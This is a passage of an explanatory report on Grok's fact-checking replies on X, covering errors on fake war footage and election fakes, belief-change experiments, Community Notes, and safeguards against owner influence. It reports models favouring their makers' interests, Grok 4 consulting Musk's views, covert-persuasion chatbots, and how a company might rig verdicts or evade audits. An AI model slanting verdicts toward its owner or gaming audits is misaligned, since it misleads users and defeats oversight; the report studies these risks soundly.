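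In one, an AI-generated video of a ruined airport, supposedly in Tel Aviv, reached 6.8 million views. The man who posted it challenged people to ask Grok whether it was real. He asked too, and Grok contradicted him. Other users then tagged Grok 353 times and got 312 replies. Before a Community Note appeared, 31% of the replies confirmed that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Some others placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. Grok also reported reading "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" in the video, where the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

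Grok's error rate was 31%, so if two users had asked separately, there would have been a 43% chance that it confirmed the video as real to one but not the other. It sometimes reversed itself within the same minute. Grok began citing the note within about a minute of the note's first recorded appearance, and cited it 67 times. Its accuracy improved, but it still told some users that the footage looked real.

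Accurate news reports could also lead Grok to a wrong verdict. When users asked about another fake video, of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, Grok found reports from CBS, CNN and *Newsweek* about Iranian strikes and concluded that the video was probably authentic. The strikes had happened, but the video didn't show them. Reports that an event happened can't establish whether a particular video of it is genuine.

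Grok was more consistent about a post's written claim that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel. DFRLab examined more than 170 replies and found that Grok consistently told users it couldn't verify the claim.

The same problems recurred in the 2026 war with Iran. ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026) describes how accounts supporting the Iranian government presented a video of an earlier Israeli strike in Gaza as Iranian strikes on Israel. Grok told users the footage was recent. It also told them that the message on a fake picture of a missile read "Death to Israel", when the message was about victims of "Epstein Island".

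In March the Irish broadcaster RTÉ also found many inaccurate replies from Grok about the war. The broadcaster also reported that one account had passed off a video of a fire at Glasgow's Central Station as Tel Aviv. A note with the correct location already existed, but only certain users could see it. Unlike in the MSNBC case, waiting for raters kept accurate information from the public.

Grok did better when human fact-checkers had already checked a claim. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) found that some of Grok's accurate wartime replies cited professionals, including the Iranian fact-checking service Factnameh. In these cases, Grok was spreading fact-checkers' work more than replacing it. But Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, warns that Grok may also draw on false viral posts.

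Grok still had trouble with images in September 2026, when an altered photograph circulated of Trump's White House dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026), Grok repeatedly called the photograph authentic. ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it, and Microsoft's Copilot answered that it didn't have enough evidence. One photograph isn't enough to rank the four chatbots, but the other responses show that Grok's mistake was avoidable.

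### Election fakes before the 2026 midterms

In late October 2026, a fake local news report claimed that four former staffers had accused Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio, of sexual assault. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, attributed the report to Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation. Similar videos targeted the Democratic candidate in Texas. MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) reported that the makers had misused real people's names and photographs.

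When the journalist Craig Unger asked Grok about the accusations against Brown, it answered that Storm-1516 had fabricated them. The answer didn't suit the politics of Musk, who had given about $445 million to groups supporting Republicans, according to Unger's (2026) *Even Grok Admits That X Is Promoting Lies*. But Grok probably relied on the work of human investigators such as NewsGuard. Another fact-checking site, Lead Stories, published its own debunking on 28 October.

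Unger complained that Grok corrected the story only for people who asked, while X spread it to everyone else. Grok's reply to him listed more than 3 million combined views for four accounts sharing the accusations, compared with about 5,000 for two posts debunking them. A chatbot's count of views is weak evidence, but a large gap is plausible. Unger also accuses Grok of promoting the story, which confuses Grok with X's feed. The distinction matters less for the owner's conflict of interest, because the same company runs both.

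NewsGuard found that 93.1% of the false claims about the election had no Community Note, according to EconoTimes' *NewsGuard Says X Left 93.1% of False Midterm Claims Unflagged* (2026). Musk had shared at least four of the claims without notes. The percentage needs some caution because the news agency AFP reported it without explaining the calculation, according to EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026). Still, 93.0% of the posts that Grok judged false in January and February of the same year had no displayed note, which is close to NewsGuard's figure.

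Chatbots seem to handle familiar election myths better than new fakes. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Popular chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but most couldn't recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves. That difference would explain why Grok could firmly tell David J. Freeman that Trump lost in 2020 and still vouch for an altered photograph.

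The research company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). This figure isn't comparable with the error rate of a verdict, because longer answers leave more room for error, and a chatbot can get a date wrong and still be right about the main claim.

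### Grok, notes and professionals side by side

This table's figures for Grok and Community Notes come from Wack and Warren's data for early 2026. The table leaves out accuracy because the studies measured it in such different ways.

| | Grok | Community Notes | Professional fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Median of 59 seconds after a request | Median of 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok, when a note is displayed at all | No comparable figure |
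| Coverage | At least 83% of requests | 3.3% of the posts users asked Grok about, and never to confirm a post | About 118,000 claims checked by 39 organisations in 30 years |
| Sourcing | 30% of answers name or link to a source | Notes normally link to sources, which raters can check | Articles normally set out the evidence |
| Openness to audit | Public replies and some published prompts, but not the training data or a record of what Grok read | Public notes, ratings and scoring code | Public articles, but not the editors' discussions |
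| Who can change the outcome | The company, at every stage | Raters decide on each note, but the company sets the rules | The organisation's editors, though a funder can withdraw its money |

Of the three, Grok is the most useful to someone who needs an answer urgently and the least useful to someone who doubts the platform's owner. Professional fact-checkers are hard to replace when checking a claim requires calling a witness or tracing a video to its source. Grok and Community Notes volunteers can do little of that work themselves, so they depend on other people having done it.

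Mantzarlis strongly advises against trusting Grok on one-off questions about fast-moving news or pictures of a conflict, though he accepts that it may be right more often than wrong overall. That seems a fair reading of the evidence. Ben can reasonably use it to check an old quotation or a published price, especially if it gives a link, but he shouldn't use it to decide whether a video from this morning is real.

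### Why accuracy doesn't measure partiality

A judge biased toward the platform's owner can be as accurate overall as an impartial one. Suppose each decides 10,000 disputes and gets 95% of them right, making 500 mistakes. In 100 of the disputes, someone has accused the owner of something, and half of those accusations are true. The impartial judge gets about 5 of the 100 wrong, some in the owner's favour and some against. The biased judge clears the owner every time and so gets 50 wrong, but makes only 450 mistakes in the other 9,900 disputes.

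Small samples are even less informative. If 1% of requests were about Musk, a sample of 188 posts would contain about two on average, and roughly one such sample in seven would contain none. Even if Renault and colleagues had found that Grok agreed perfectly with the fact-checkers, they might have learned nothing about how it treats Musk.

Grok's failures also don't show that it favours Musk. He had no obvious interest in whether users believed that an airport in Tel Aviv was in ruins. Grok's errors about the war look like those of a system that can't reliably recognise fake footage, and a chatbot with no conflict of interest could have made the same ones.

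Frequent mistakes make partiality harder to notice, though. If Grok is wrong about a quarter of the time, as the estimate from the 188 posts suggests, a false answer clearing Tesla looks like an ordinary error, and the company can plausibly call it one.

Wack and Warren have published the identifiers of the requests and posts they analysed, along with Grok's verdicts, so other researchers could pick out the posts about Musk and his companies. If these made up 1% of the 19,042 posts with a clear verdict, there would be about 190, too few to detect a lean of 10 percentage points. But the data came from a 10% sample, so the full set of requests from the same two months should contain about ten times as many such posts.

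## What the verdicts do to users' beliefs and to other ways of checking

The owner's conflict of interest could do a lot of harm if people believed Grok's verdicts and gave up other ways of checking, but little if they ignored the verdicts. There is fairly good evidence that people believe AI fact-checks, and much weaker evidence that Grok is driving out Community Notes.

### How far a verdict moves belief

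In a preregistered survey experiment, Renault and colleagues showed AI fact-checks to 1,592 Americans. The fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. The comparison is loose because the earlier studies used different participants and claims, but it suggests that readers don't dismiss a verdict just because a machine wrote it.

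In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built and tested two chatbots with an obvious political lean, both using OpenAI's GPT-5.1. One took its news from left-leaning outlets such as the Guardian and Mother Jones, and the other from right-leaning ones such as Fox News and Breitbart. Each had instructions to express its own side's principles, open with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable, and cite at least three sources, including a fact-checking site such as Snopes where possible.

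The 705 participants, all American adults, rated their trust in eight recent political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed the headlines with a chatbot, and rated them again. Half the headlines were true. In one study, 412 people used both chatbots, for four headlines each. In the other, 293 people chose one chatbot and used it throughout. The table gives the average change in trust.

| Headline and verdict | People who used both chatbots | People who chose one |
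|---|---|---|
| True headline, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

Wrong verdicts on true headlines lowered trust about as much as right ones raised it, though the figures for wrong verdicts rest on far fewer ratings because both chatbots were right at least 80% of the time. The experiment had no group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, but a second rating alone can't explain why trust moved in the direction of the verdict. A bigger worry is that people may have changed their ratings because they thought the researchers expected it. They also rated the headlines straight after the conversation, so the changes may not have lasted.

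If a Tesla owner asks Grok about a true report of jammed doors and Grok answers "false", that is the error in the second row, and it is also the error that would suit Musk. Calling a true headline false lowered trust in it at least twice as much as calling a false headline true raised it. This may be partly because people trusted the true headlines more to begin with, so their trust could drop by more.

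The same numbers give Grok's defenders some support. A chatbot that gave only clear verdicts would raise average trust in true headlines if it was right slightly more than half the time. Grok's accuracy, estimated roughly from its agreement with fact-checkers, is 73%. At that rate, trust in true headlines would rise by about 0.4 of a point on average (0.73 × 0.93 − 0.27 × 0.96). Grok could therefore make its users better informed overall while misleading them about Tesla.

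Chatbots seem to be nearly as persuasive when they argue for falsehoods as when they argue against them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. The chatbots could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. People whose chatbot argued for the theory rated the chatbot as more informative, and came away trusting AI more, than people whose chatbot argued against it.

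Some of their other results are more encouraging. A later correction reversed the damage, and an instruction to give only accurate information made the chatbots much worse at promoting conspiracies. Conversations that debunked a theory greatly improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while conversations that promoted one had little effect on them. A false verdict might therefore mislead Ben without much changing what he posts, but he will stay misled unless he also sees a correction.

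An older experiment by DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, found less benefit. It gave people fact-checks from ChatGPT, which identified 90% of the false headlines, but the fact-checks did not make people significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones. He and colleagues point out that ChatGPT had called only 15% of the true headlines true and could not search the web. A chatbot that is good at spotting false claims may do little for its readers if it hedges about true ones.

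Confirming true claims may be especially useful, because people are worse at recognising true news than false news, according to a review of 67 articles cited in *Fact-check?*. The public seems to have a realistic idea of how often Grok confirms a post. In a September 2026 survey, Wack and Warren asked 1,000 American adults how often Grok answers "true". The median guess was 45–54%, and 51% of Grok's clear verdicts in their data were "true".

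### Reactions to Grok split by party

When Renault and colleagues told participants which chatbot had written a fact-check, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok but not to Perplexity. On X the account name appears above every reply, so the version of the experiment that named the chatbot is the realistic one.

Perplexity is the natural comparison for Grok, because its bot does the same job on X but Musk doesn't control its answers. If readers had split by party over both bots, the cause might have been their attitudes to AI. A split over Grok alone suggests a cause specific to Grok, such as Musk's ownership, his politics, or press coverage of the bot's worst answers. Or people may have heard less about Perplexity and have no opinion of it. To test whether the owner matters, researchers could show everyone the same verdict from the same unfamiliar chatbot and vary only what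 they say about its owner.

A conflict of interest gives readers a reason to doubt only the verdicts that suit Musk, so deciding whether to trust Grok by party loyalty is a poor defence against it. Democrats who distrusted everything Grok wrote would reject many good answers, and Republicans who trusted everything it wrote would have no protection when it wrongly cleared Tesla.

People also choose their chatbots partly by politics. Republicans were more likely to ask Grok for fact-checks and Democrats to ask Perplexity, although members of both parties asked more often about Republicans' posts. When He and colleagues let people choose a chatbot, 89% of liberals and 75% of moderates chose the left-leaning one, while 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

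Once people were using a chatbot, its apparent politics had little effect on their trust in headlines. Trust in false headlines fell by about the same amount whichever side the chatbot seemed to be on. The only exception was when a chatbot correctly confirmed a true headline that was politically distant from the reader. Trust then rose less if the chatbot also seemed politically distant. An experiment described on the London School of Economics' USAPP politics blog (2025) used fictional social media posts instead of headlines. Its author suggested that AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement with such posts.

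These results are compatible if readers mind a famous owner more than a political lean. The chatbots in the experiment by He and colleagues had neither a brand nor a well-known owner, whereas Grok has both. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

Asmolov (2026), in *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order*, fears that each camp will end up with its own AI fact-checker, and expects people to settle into "fact-checking bubbles" as competing systems "generate incompatible truths". The article, a commentary mostly about governments, describes Russian chatbots that heavily censor discussion of the war in Ukraine, and state-backed projects that use the language of fact-checking to dismiss accurate reports.

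A bubble of this kind forms only if people choose a chatbot by politics and the chatbots disagree. Some people on X do choose this way, but disagreement is less common, since Grok and Perplexity flatly contradicted each other on only about one post in seven. The left-leaning and right-leaning chatbots that He and colleagues built also both labelled most headlines correctly, although the right-leaning one was slightly less accurate. So if Ana asked Perplexity and Ben asked Grok, they would still get the same answer most of the time. The exceptions could do more harm if they were concentrated on Musk and his companies, because each side could then cite a chatbot that supported its view.

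Asmolov would rather have AI systems set out competing interpretations, and the assumptions behind them, than rule on what is true. That could help with an argument about who is to blame for a war, but it wouldn't help Ana and Ben, whose question of whether Starlink has raised its price twice this year has a factual answer. Asmolov accepts that some claims are better supported than others, but a company could still use this approach to protect itself, by presenting a well-documented fault in its product as one of several perspectives.

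### Slow persuasion that users don't notice

A chatbot might also change people's views gradually, through a slant too slight for anyone to notice. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this over two months with 3,160 people, whom they assigned at random to three groups:

- One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally.
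- Another used an ordinary chatbot.
- The last used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. If the groups were of equal size, each had about 1,050 people, too few for a simple comparison between two of them to distinguish a shift of 0.034 from zero. The covert argument may have had no effect, or an effect a few times larger than the estimate, which would still be much smaller than that of the open conversation.

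Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion, because a chatbot can't force people to sit through an argument. That is good evidence against the fear that Grok will quietly change its users' politics while they ask about other things. Grok may also be a weak persuader, since it was the least persuasive of the seven models that Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, in experiments with 19,145 people.

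The result is much less reassuring about verdicts on facts. The covert chatbot had to wait for its subject to come up, which may not have happened often, whereas a user who tags Grok under a post about Starlink has already raised the subject and wants an answer. Opinions on economic policy also rest partly on values and years of experience, while Ben may know nothing about Starlink's prices except what Grok tells him. And a false verdict can do harm at once, without changing anyone's politics. For example, someone might buy a car because Grok wrongly cleared it of a fault.

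A verdict can also change beliefs without sounding persuasive. In the experiments in *Just the Facts* (2026), a chatbot that supplied relevant facts and counterarguments, with no instruction to persuade, lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 11.6 points. The effect was not detectably different when the chatbot was trying to persuade, or when people were warned about the attempt to persuade them. The chatbot did much worse only when it had to argue without evidence. Answers about half as long very probably kept at least half of the effect, but Grok's replies are shorter still and often name no source, so they may change beliefs less.

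Velez and colleagues could adapt their experiment to test this. A chatbot would answer factual questions accurately for eight weeks but favour one invented company whenever someone asked about it. The researchers would then measure what people believed about that company. A change in those beliefs would be far closer to what critics of Grok worry about than a shift of opinion on economic policy.

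### Whether Grok is drawing people away from Community Notes

A user who doubts a post on X can ask Grok about it or request a Community Note. Chuai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Request a Note*, studied 98,685 posts for which users had requested notes. Both requests serve much the same need, and Grok usually answers within minutes, so at least some users have probably switched from requesting notes to asking Grok.

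Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou looked for such a switch in the three months after Grok's launch. As Indicator reported, they found statistically significant declines in note requests, contributors, notes written and ratings. They measured these declines against a trend line, which works as follows:

1. Collect the figures for the three months before the launch.
2. Fit a trend to them.
3. Extend the trend over the next three months, as an estimate of what would have happened without Grok.
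4. Subtract the estimate from the real figures, and attribute the difference to Grok.

The method depends heavily on the assumption that the trend would have continued. Suppose contributors wrote 9,000 notes in the first week and 10,200 in the thirteenth, an increase of 100 a week. Thirteen weeks later, the trend line would reach 11,500. If contributors wrote 10,000 notes that week, the estimated effect of Grok would be a loss of 1,500 notes, or 13%, even though weekly output had fallen by only 2% since the launch. If a busy news season had caused the earlier rise, the rise might have ended even without Grok.

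Unusual events occurred both before and after the launch. In January 2025, Trump returned to office and Meta announced that it would replace its American fact-checkers with a system like Community Notes, which brought X's version a lot of attention. In the three months after the launch, the outage briefly hid every note and sharply reduced the number of contributors. Unless researchers using this method allow for such events, they will mistake the effects of those events for effects of Grok.

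Community Notes also had problems before anyone could tag Grok. Note writers were already leaving sooner than they used to, and *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) reports that the share of notes that raters found helpful fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025. The trend-line method can account for a steady decline, because the line would slope downwards as well. But if the decline was already speeding up, a straight line would miss the acceleration and the method would attribute it to Grok.

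Renault and colleagues also noticed a large drop in proposed Community Notes after the launch. They suggested that chatbots may replace Community Notes more than complement it, but cautioned that they had no causal evidence.

Bobek and colleagues, however, concluded from their own data that Grok and Community Notes run largely in parallel. They examined 69,157 posts that users had asked Grok about in the spring of 2025. After allowing for each post's popularity, subject and author, they found that posts that drew more questions to Grok were not significantly more or less likely to get a note request or a displayed note.

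That finding conflicts with Zhou and Hou's less than it seems to. Every post in the sample had at least one question to Grok, so there was no comparison with posts where nobody had asked Grok. The analysis also couldn't identify volunteers who had lost interest in the whole programme. Even for a single post, two effects could cancel out. A surprising claim prompts more questions to Grok and more note requests, but each person who gets an answer has less reason to request a note. Bobek and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether Grok affects how often or how quickly notes appear.

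Two interruptions to Grok in 2025 may provide better evidence of whether it replaces Community Notes. The company switched off Grok's text replies in July, and X briefly suspended the account in August. If users turn to Grok instead of requesting notes, requests should have risen within hours of each interruption and fallen again when Grok returned. X publishes the times of the requests, so outsiders could check. The July shutdown is the less reliable test, because a scandal over Grok's praise of Hitler was filling X with unusual posts.

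The March 2026 paywall offers another test. If people had been using Grok in place of notes, those who lost access should have started requesting more notes, while paying subscribers should have carried on as usual. But *Fact-check?* describes the restriction as applying at times of high demand, so researchers would need to know when free users were shut out. AI systems were also writing many of the notes by then, so requests and ratings would be better measures of human effort than the number of notes.

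X could settle the question by hiding Grok's replies from a random sample of users for a month. It could then compare how often those users and everyone else requested notes, rated them, or opened a news article to check a claim. The article visits matter because nobody has measured whether people who ask Grok stop checking for themselves. In the spring of 2025, most people who tagged Grok did so only once, too few times to form a habit.

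If Grok is displacing other ways of checking claims, its own answers are likely to get worse, because it would have less fact-checking by volunteers and professionals to draw on. People it had misled would also be less likely to see a correction that could change their minds.

### Screenshots of verdicts as weapons

In June 2025 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, posted genuine photographs of National Guard troops sleeping on floors in Los Angeles. Al Jazeera reported that one X user accused him of sharing fakes, citing a screenshot in which Grok replied that it could not find the photographs' exact source. In another reply, Grok dated them to the 2021 withdrawal from Afghanistan.

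A user can post a screenshot of a chatbot's answer as evidence against someone else. The Quint, an Indian news site, describes a woman who answered her critics with a screenshot of Grok endorsing her comparison of schooling in two Indian states. Grok had written that there was "no agenda, just numbers talking". Someone then asked Perplexity, which also agreed with her. When other users reworded the question, Perplexity's answer changed, and one of the new answers explained why the comparison might mislead.

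A screenshot of a verdict leaves out most of what a reader would need to judge it. It may not include the question, which could have been leading, and readers can't click on its links. If Grok later posts a correction or the company deletes the reply, the screenshot doesn't change. People can also ask repeatedly and post only the answer they like. At Grok's 31% error rate on the fake airport video, someone who asked five times would have an 84% chance of getting at least one reply that supported the fake, if the replies were independent.

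False Community Notes can also spread before raters have finished assessing them. Sofia Rubinson, an editor at NewsGuard, told the Columbia Journalism Review that the false note about MSNBC's protest footage was the first she could remember spreading that early as a screenshot.

View counts on Grok's replies don't include views of screenshots. The typical reply has only a few dozen views, but if someone with a million followers posts a screenshot of it, X credits the views to that person's post. Screenshots shared on other networks or in private messages don't appear in X's figures at all. The low counts are therefore good evidence that few people read a typical reply in its thread, but poor evidence of how many people see the few verdicts that users share to use against opponents.

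Screenshots also let Musk benefit from Grok without changing it. Even an impartial chatbot that often makes mistakes will sometimes wrongly clear Tesla, and he or his admirers can pick out those replies and show them to a huge audience. Musk has already posted a Grok answer that echoed his own opinions and that nobody else could reproduce. Researchers could measure how much this happens by searching images on X for the text of Grok's replies and comparing the total views of verdicts that suit Musk with those of verdicts that don't.

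## Safeguards for independence and what each would prevent

SpaceXAI can slant a verdict through Grok's training, system prompt or search, and it can delete a reply it dislikes. No proposed safeguard reliably covers all four methods, and most safeguards need the company's cooperation.

### Publishing the system prompt

After Grok's "white genocide" replies in May 2025, xAI began posting the chatbot's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub and promised to keep them up to date. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, urged AI companies to publish their prompts in its post *Make the Prompt Public*.

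GitHub keeps a dated record of every edit, so anyone can compare a new prompt with the old one. In July 2025, this let Willison (2025) link to the exact line that xAI had added to stop Grok 4 from adopting Musk's opinions. He also found a second edit, which told Grok not to trust the web about its own identity. Grok had been searching for its surname and finding a meme about "MechaHitler". Readers could also see that xAI later added the words "even when asked".

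For a while, xAI was more open than most of its competitors. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight companies in November 2025 and found that only xAI and Anthropic published their system prompts. xAI's collection included some of the text that the company inserts into requests sent through the developer interface. The extra tokens that Convovo noticed in October 2026 may have been text of this kind.

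The collection is now out of date. In September 2026, SpaceXAI's GitHub page showed that the company had updated other projects that month but had last changed the prompts on 18 November 2025. By then it had released Grok 4.6, according to the news list in xAI's *Grok Voice 3.0*. The @grok prompt may have stayed the same for ten months, but it changed several times in July 2025 alone, so the company has more likely stopped publishing its edits. In April 2026, Willison already described Anthropic as the only major lab that published the prompts for its chat systems.

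The collection had gaps even when xAI was updating it. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison noticed that it had never included one of the lines xAI blamed for the antisemitic replies. He proposed that the public copy should update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. That would prevent an owner from forgetting to update the public copy, but an owner that wanted to hide instructions could still add them somewhere else and leave them out.

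A complete change log would cover only one control point, the prompt. The Decoder reported that Grok 4 looked up Musk's views even though its prompt didn't tell it to, so nobody could have predicted that behaviour by reading the prompt. Readers who commented on the AI Futures Project's post objected that much of a model's bias comes from training, and one wanted companies to publish at least an outline of their training data. Few companies do. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave xAI, OpenAI and Google no points for basic information about their models.

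In July 2026 Musk promised to go further and publish all of X's code, according to *Elon Musk pledges to make X open source after Grok backlash* (Mullick, 2026). That could reveal rules that move posts up or down in search, which would help with retrieval. In September the company's GitHub page listed nine projects, including the algorithm for X's main feed but not the rest of the network's code.

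People can rely on a voluntary safeguard only if outsiders would notice its removal. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) describes how Musk's encyclopedia stopped reviewing edits without announcing it.

### Disclosing the conflict in the reply

Finke and Casper suggest that companies train their models to disclose conflicts of interest. When a user asks about Tesla, for example, Grok could add that the man who controls its maker also runs Tesla. In one answer from their experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 told the user to "take my analysis with appropriate skepticism". But the Claude models that sometimes disclosed the conflict still favoured Anthropic, so disclosure does not guarantee impartiality.

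Disclosure can also make advice worse. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in which students estimated the value of the coins in several jars. They saw the jars only briefly and from a distance, but got advice from students who had looked more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were accurate. Others earned more if the estimates were too high, and the researchers disclosed this incentive to only some of the estimators.

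Advisers without a conflict suggested about $16 per jar on average. Advisers with a conflict suggested about $20 when the conflict was secret and about $24 when the estimators knew about it. Estimators who knew discounted the advice, but not by enough. Their own estimates averaged about $18, compared with $17 among those who didn't know.

The researchers gave two likely reasons. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount their advice, and they may feel less guilty about exaggerating after giving a warning. Neither motive makes much sense for a chatbot, but the people who train and instruct Grok could have both. A manager might worry less about Grok's answers on Tesla if each one carried a warning.

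In a later, more encouraging experiment by Sunita Sah and Loewenstein, having to disclose a conflict of interest led more advisers to avoid it when they had that choice. SpaceXAI's owner runs Tesla, which the company can't easily change, but it could avoid judging disputes about Tesla.

Disclosure can only help readers see which answers to check. It doesn't limit the company's control at any of the four points. An owner who wanted to weaken disclosure could put the same notice under every reply, including those on unrelated topics such as football, until people stopped reading it.

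### Recusal in disputes that involve the owner

When a judge has a conflict of interest, courts give the case to someone else. Claude Opus 4.7 came close to this in one answer in Finke and Casper's experiment. A user asked whether to boycott Anthropic, and it declined to say because it had "an obvious conflict of interest".

On X, Grok could reply that it doesn't judge disputes about Musk's companies and pass the question to another company's model. If that model ran its own search and posted from its own account, SpaceXAI's training, prompts and retrieval would no longer affect the answer. X could still delete the reply or show it to fewer people.

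Recusal shouldn't be difficult to engineer, since Musk has said that Grok Bot will send some tasks to outside models. But it would do little good if users couldn't see which model answered. *Grok Bot and Claude* (2026), an article from the automated news-checking site The Stochastic Parrot, reports that the product's documentation is inconsistent about whether they can.

Deciding which disputes to pass on is harder. Suppose 1% of requests involve the owner's interests, and a filter catches 95% of these but also flags 2% of all other requests by mistake. It would pass on about 2.9% of requests, and two-thirds of those would not involve the owner's interests. These mistakes do little harm because the users still get an answer, so the filter should err on the side of passing on too many requests.

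An unwilling owner could hand off every request that contains the word "Tesla" but keep those about a rival carmaker or a regulator that is investigating Tesla. If the company published its list of subjects, outsiders could tag Grok to check whether it followed the list, but they would still have to argue with the company about what belonged on it.

The company supplying the substitute may also have a stake. Anthropic pays SpaceX for computing power, and OpenAI has been fighting Musk in court. Google invested in SpaceX in 2015, and its sister company Waymo competes with Tesla in driverless taxis. None of them has as direct an interest in Tesla's reputation as Musk does, and X could rotate the work among them so that no single company decided every case.

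Passing these disputes to Community Notes would work less well because notes are slow and rare, they can't confirm a true accusation against Tesla, and Grok drafts many of them.

### Panels of models and a choice of checker

Finke and Casper advise journalists and researchers working on political topics to use AI systems from more than one company, or none. X could apply this by having several companies' models answer Ben separately and showing him each verdict.

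There is some evidence that models can be fairer when judging than when writing answers. The AI judges in Finke and Casper's experiment showed no significant partiality. The estimated partiality was 0.003 for xAI's judges, compared with 0.148 for the answers that xAI's models wrote. The judges were scoring other models' answers against detailed criteria, which is a different task from deciding whether an accusation is true. Still, the result suggests that a panel should answer a narrow question under fixed rules instead of writing freely.

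A panel of models limits how much SpaceXAI can influence verdicts by changing Grok, but the company would probably choose the members and word the question. It could pick models that tend to agree with Grok, or show only the majority's verdict. The members may also make the same mistakes as each other.

Another option is to let users choose their checker. In 2020 a Stanford working group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed a similar arrangement for social media, called "middleware". Independent companies would offer software to filter or label posts on a large platform, and each user would pick one.

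X already lets users choose which chatbot checks a post to some extent, because they can tag Perplexity instead of Grok. He and colleagues found that many people choose a chatbot that shares their politics, though this did less harm than one might expect because both chatbots were usually right. A bigger problem is that one user in a dispute would be choosing the judge for the other's post. Letting each of them name a checker and showing both verdicts would be fairer.

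An owner could undermine this choice without banning anyone. X could make Grok the default, which many people would never change, and charge competitors more for access. In early 2023 Twitter cut off popular outside apps such as Tweetbot and announced that it would end free access for developers.

### A disputed Tesla recall under three safeguards

Suppose Tesla has recalled one of its models because the doors can jam after a crash. Ana posts this, and Ben, who owns that model, doubts her and tags Grok.

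Suppose also that every model, if left alone, gets claims like this right 90% of the time, and that the models err independently. The table shows the chance that Ben gets the wrong verdict, first if the company leaves Grok alone and then if it has set Grok to clear Tesla regardless of the facts.

| Safeguard | Grok left alone | Grok set to clear Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure alone | 10% | 100% |
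| Recusal, with one outside model answering | 10% | 10% |
| Panel of Grok and two outside models | 2.8% | 19% |
| Panel of three outside models | 2.8% | 2.8% |

If disclosure is the only safeguard, Ben reads that Tesla hasn't recalled the car, followed by a sentence about who runs Tesla. That sentence may prompt him to look up the recall on the US road safety regulator's website, where he would learn the truth in a minute or two. But if he skips the disclosure, he will keep driving a car with a dangerous fault.

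Under recusal, the outside model searches for the recall, probably finds the official notice and tells Ben that Ana is right. Changing Grok would not affect that answer. If Grok passed the dispute to Community Notes instead, no note would ever appear for Ben.

If the company has not rigged Grok, a majority of Grok and two outside models is rarely wrong. But if Grok always clears Tesla, a single mistake by either outside model gives Tesla a majority. Both outside models are right 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so the panel has a 19% chance of reaching the wrong verdict, which is worse than one outside model alone. On these numbers, the mixed panel is the better choice unless the chance that the company has rigged Grok is more than about 44%.

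In practice the models would share some errors, so an honest panel would be wrong more than 2.8% of the time. Leaving Grok off the panel for disputes about Tesla combines the advantages of both approaches, but requires running three outside models instead of one.

### Outside audits with matched questions

Auditors could ask the public @grok account and another company's chatbot matched questions about Tesla and other carmakers. Because this tests the replies users receive, it could detect bias from training, the system prompt or retrieval. Auditors could also detect deletions by saving copies of the replies. They couldn't tell from the replies alone what had caused the bias.

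Infrequent audits can also miss brief problems. Grok 4's searches for Musk's posts lasted at most about six days before xAI told it to stop. An auditor who tested Grok on one random day each month would have only about a 20% chance of testing it during a problem that short. Asking a few questions every day would work better, and the auditor could combine the answers over months to look for a smaller, lasting bias.

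A company can try to recognise the auditors. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to reduce their emissions when they detected an official test, and regulators took years to catch it. SpaceXAI could treat the auditors' accounts differently, or train Grok on any questions they reused. Auditors would need new questions and the help of ordinary subscribers.

X also sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023, a campaign group which had studied hate speech on the network. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2024 and found that X was trying to punish the group for its speech, but a small research team might still not want to risk a lawsuit.

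### An independent board and the fact-checkers' code

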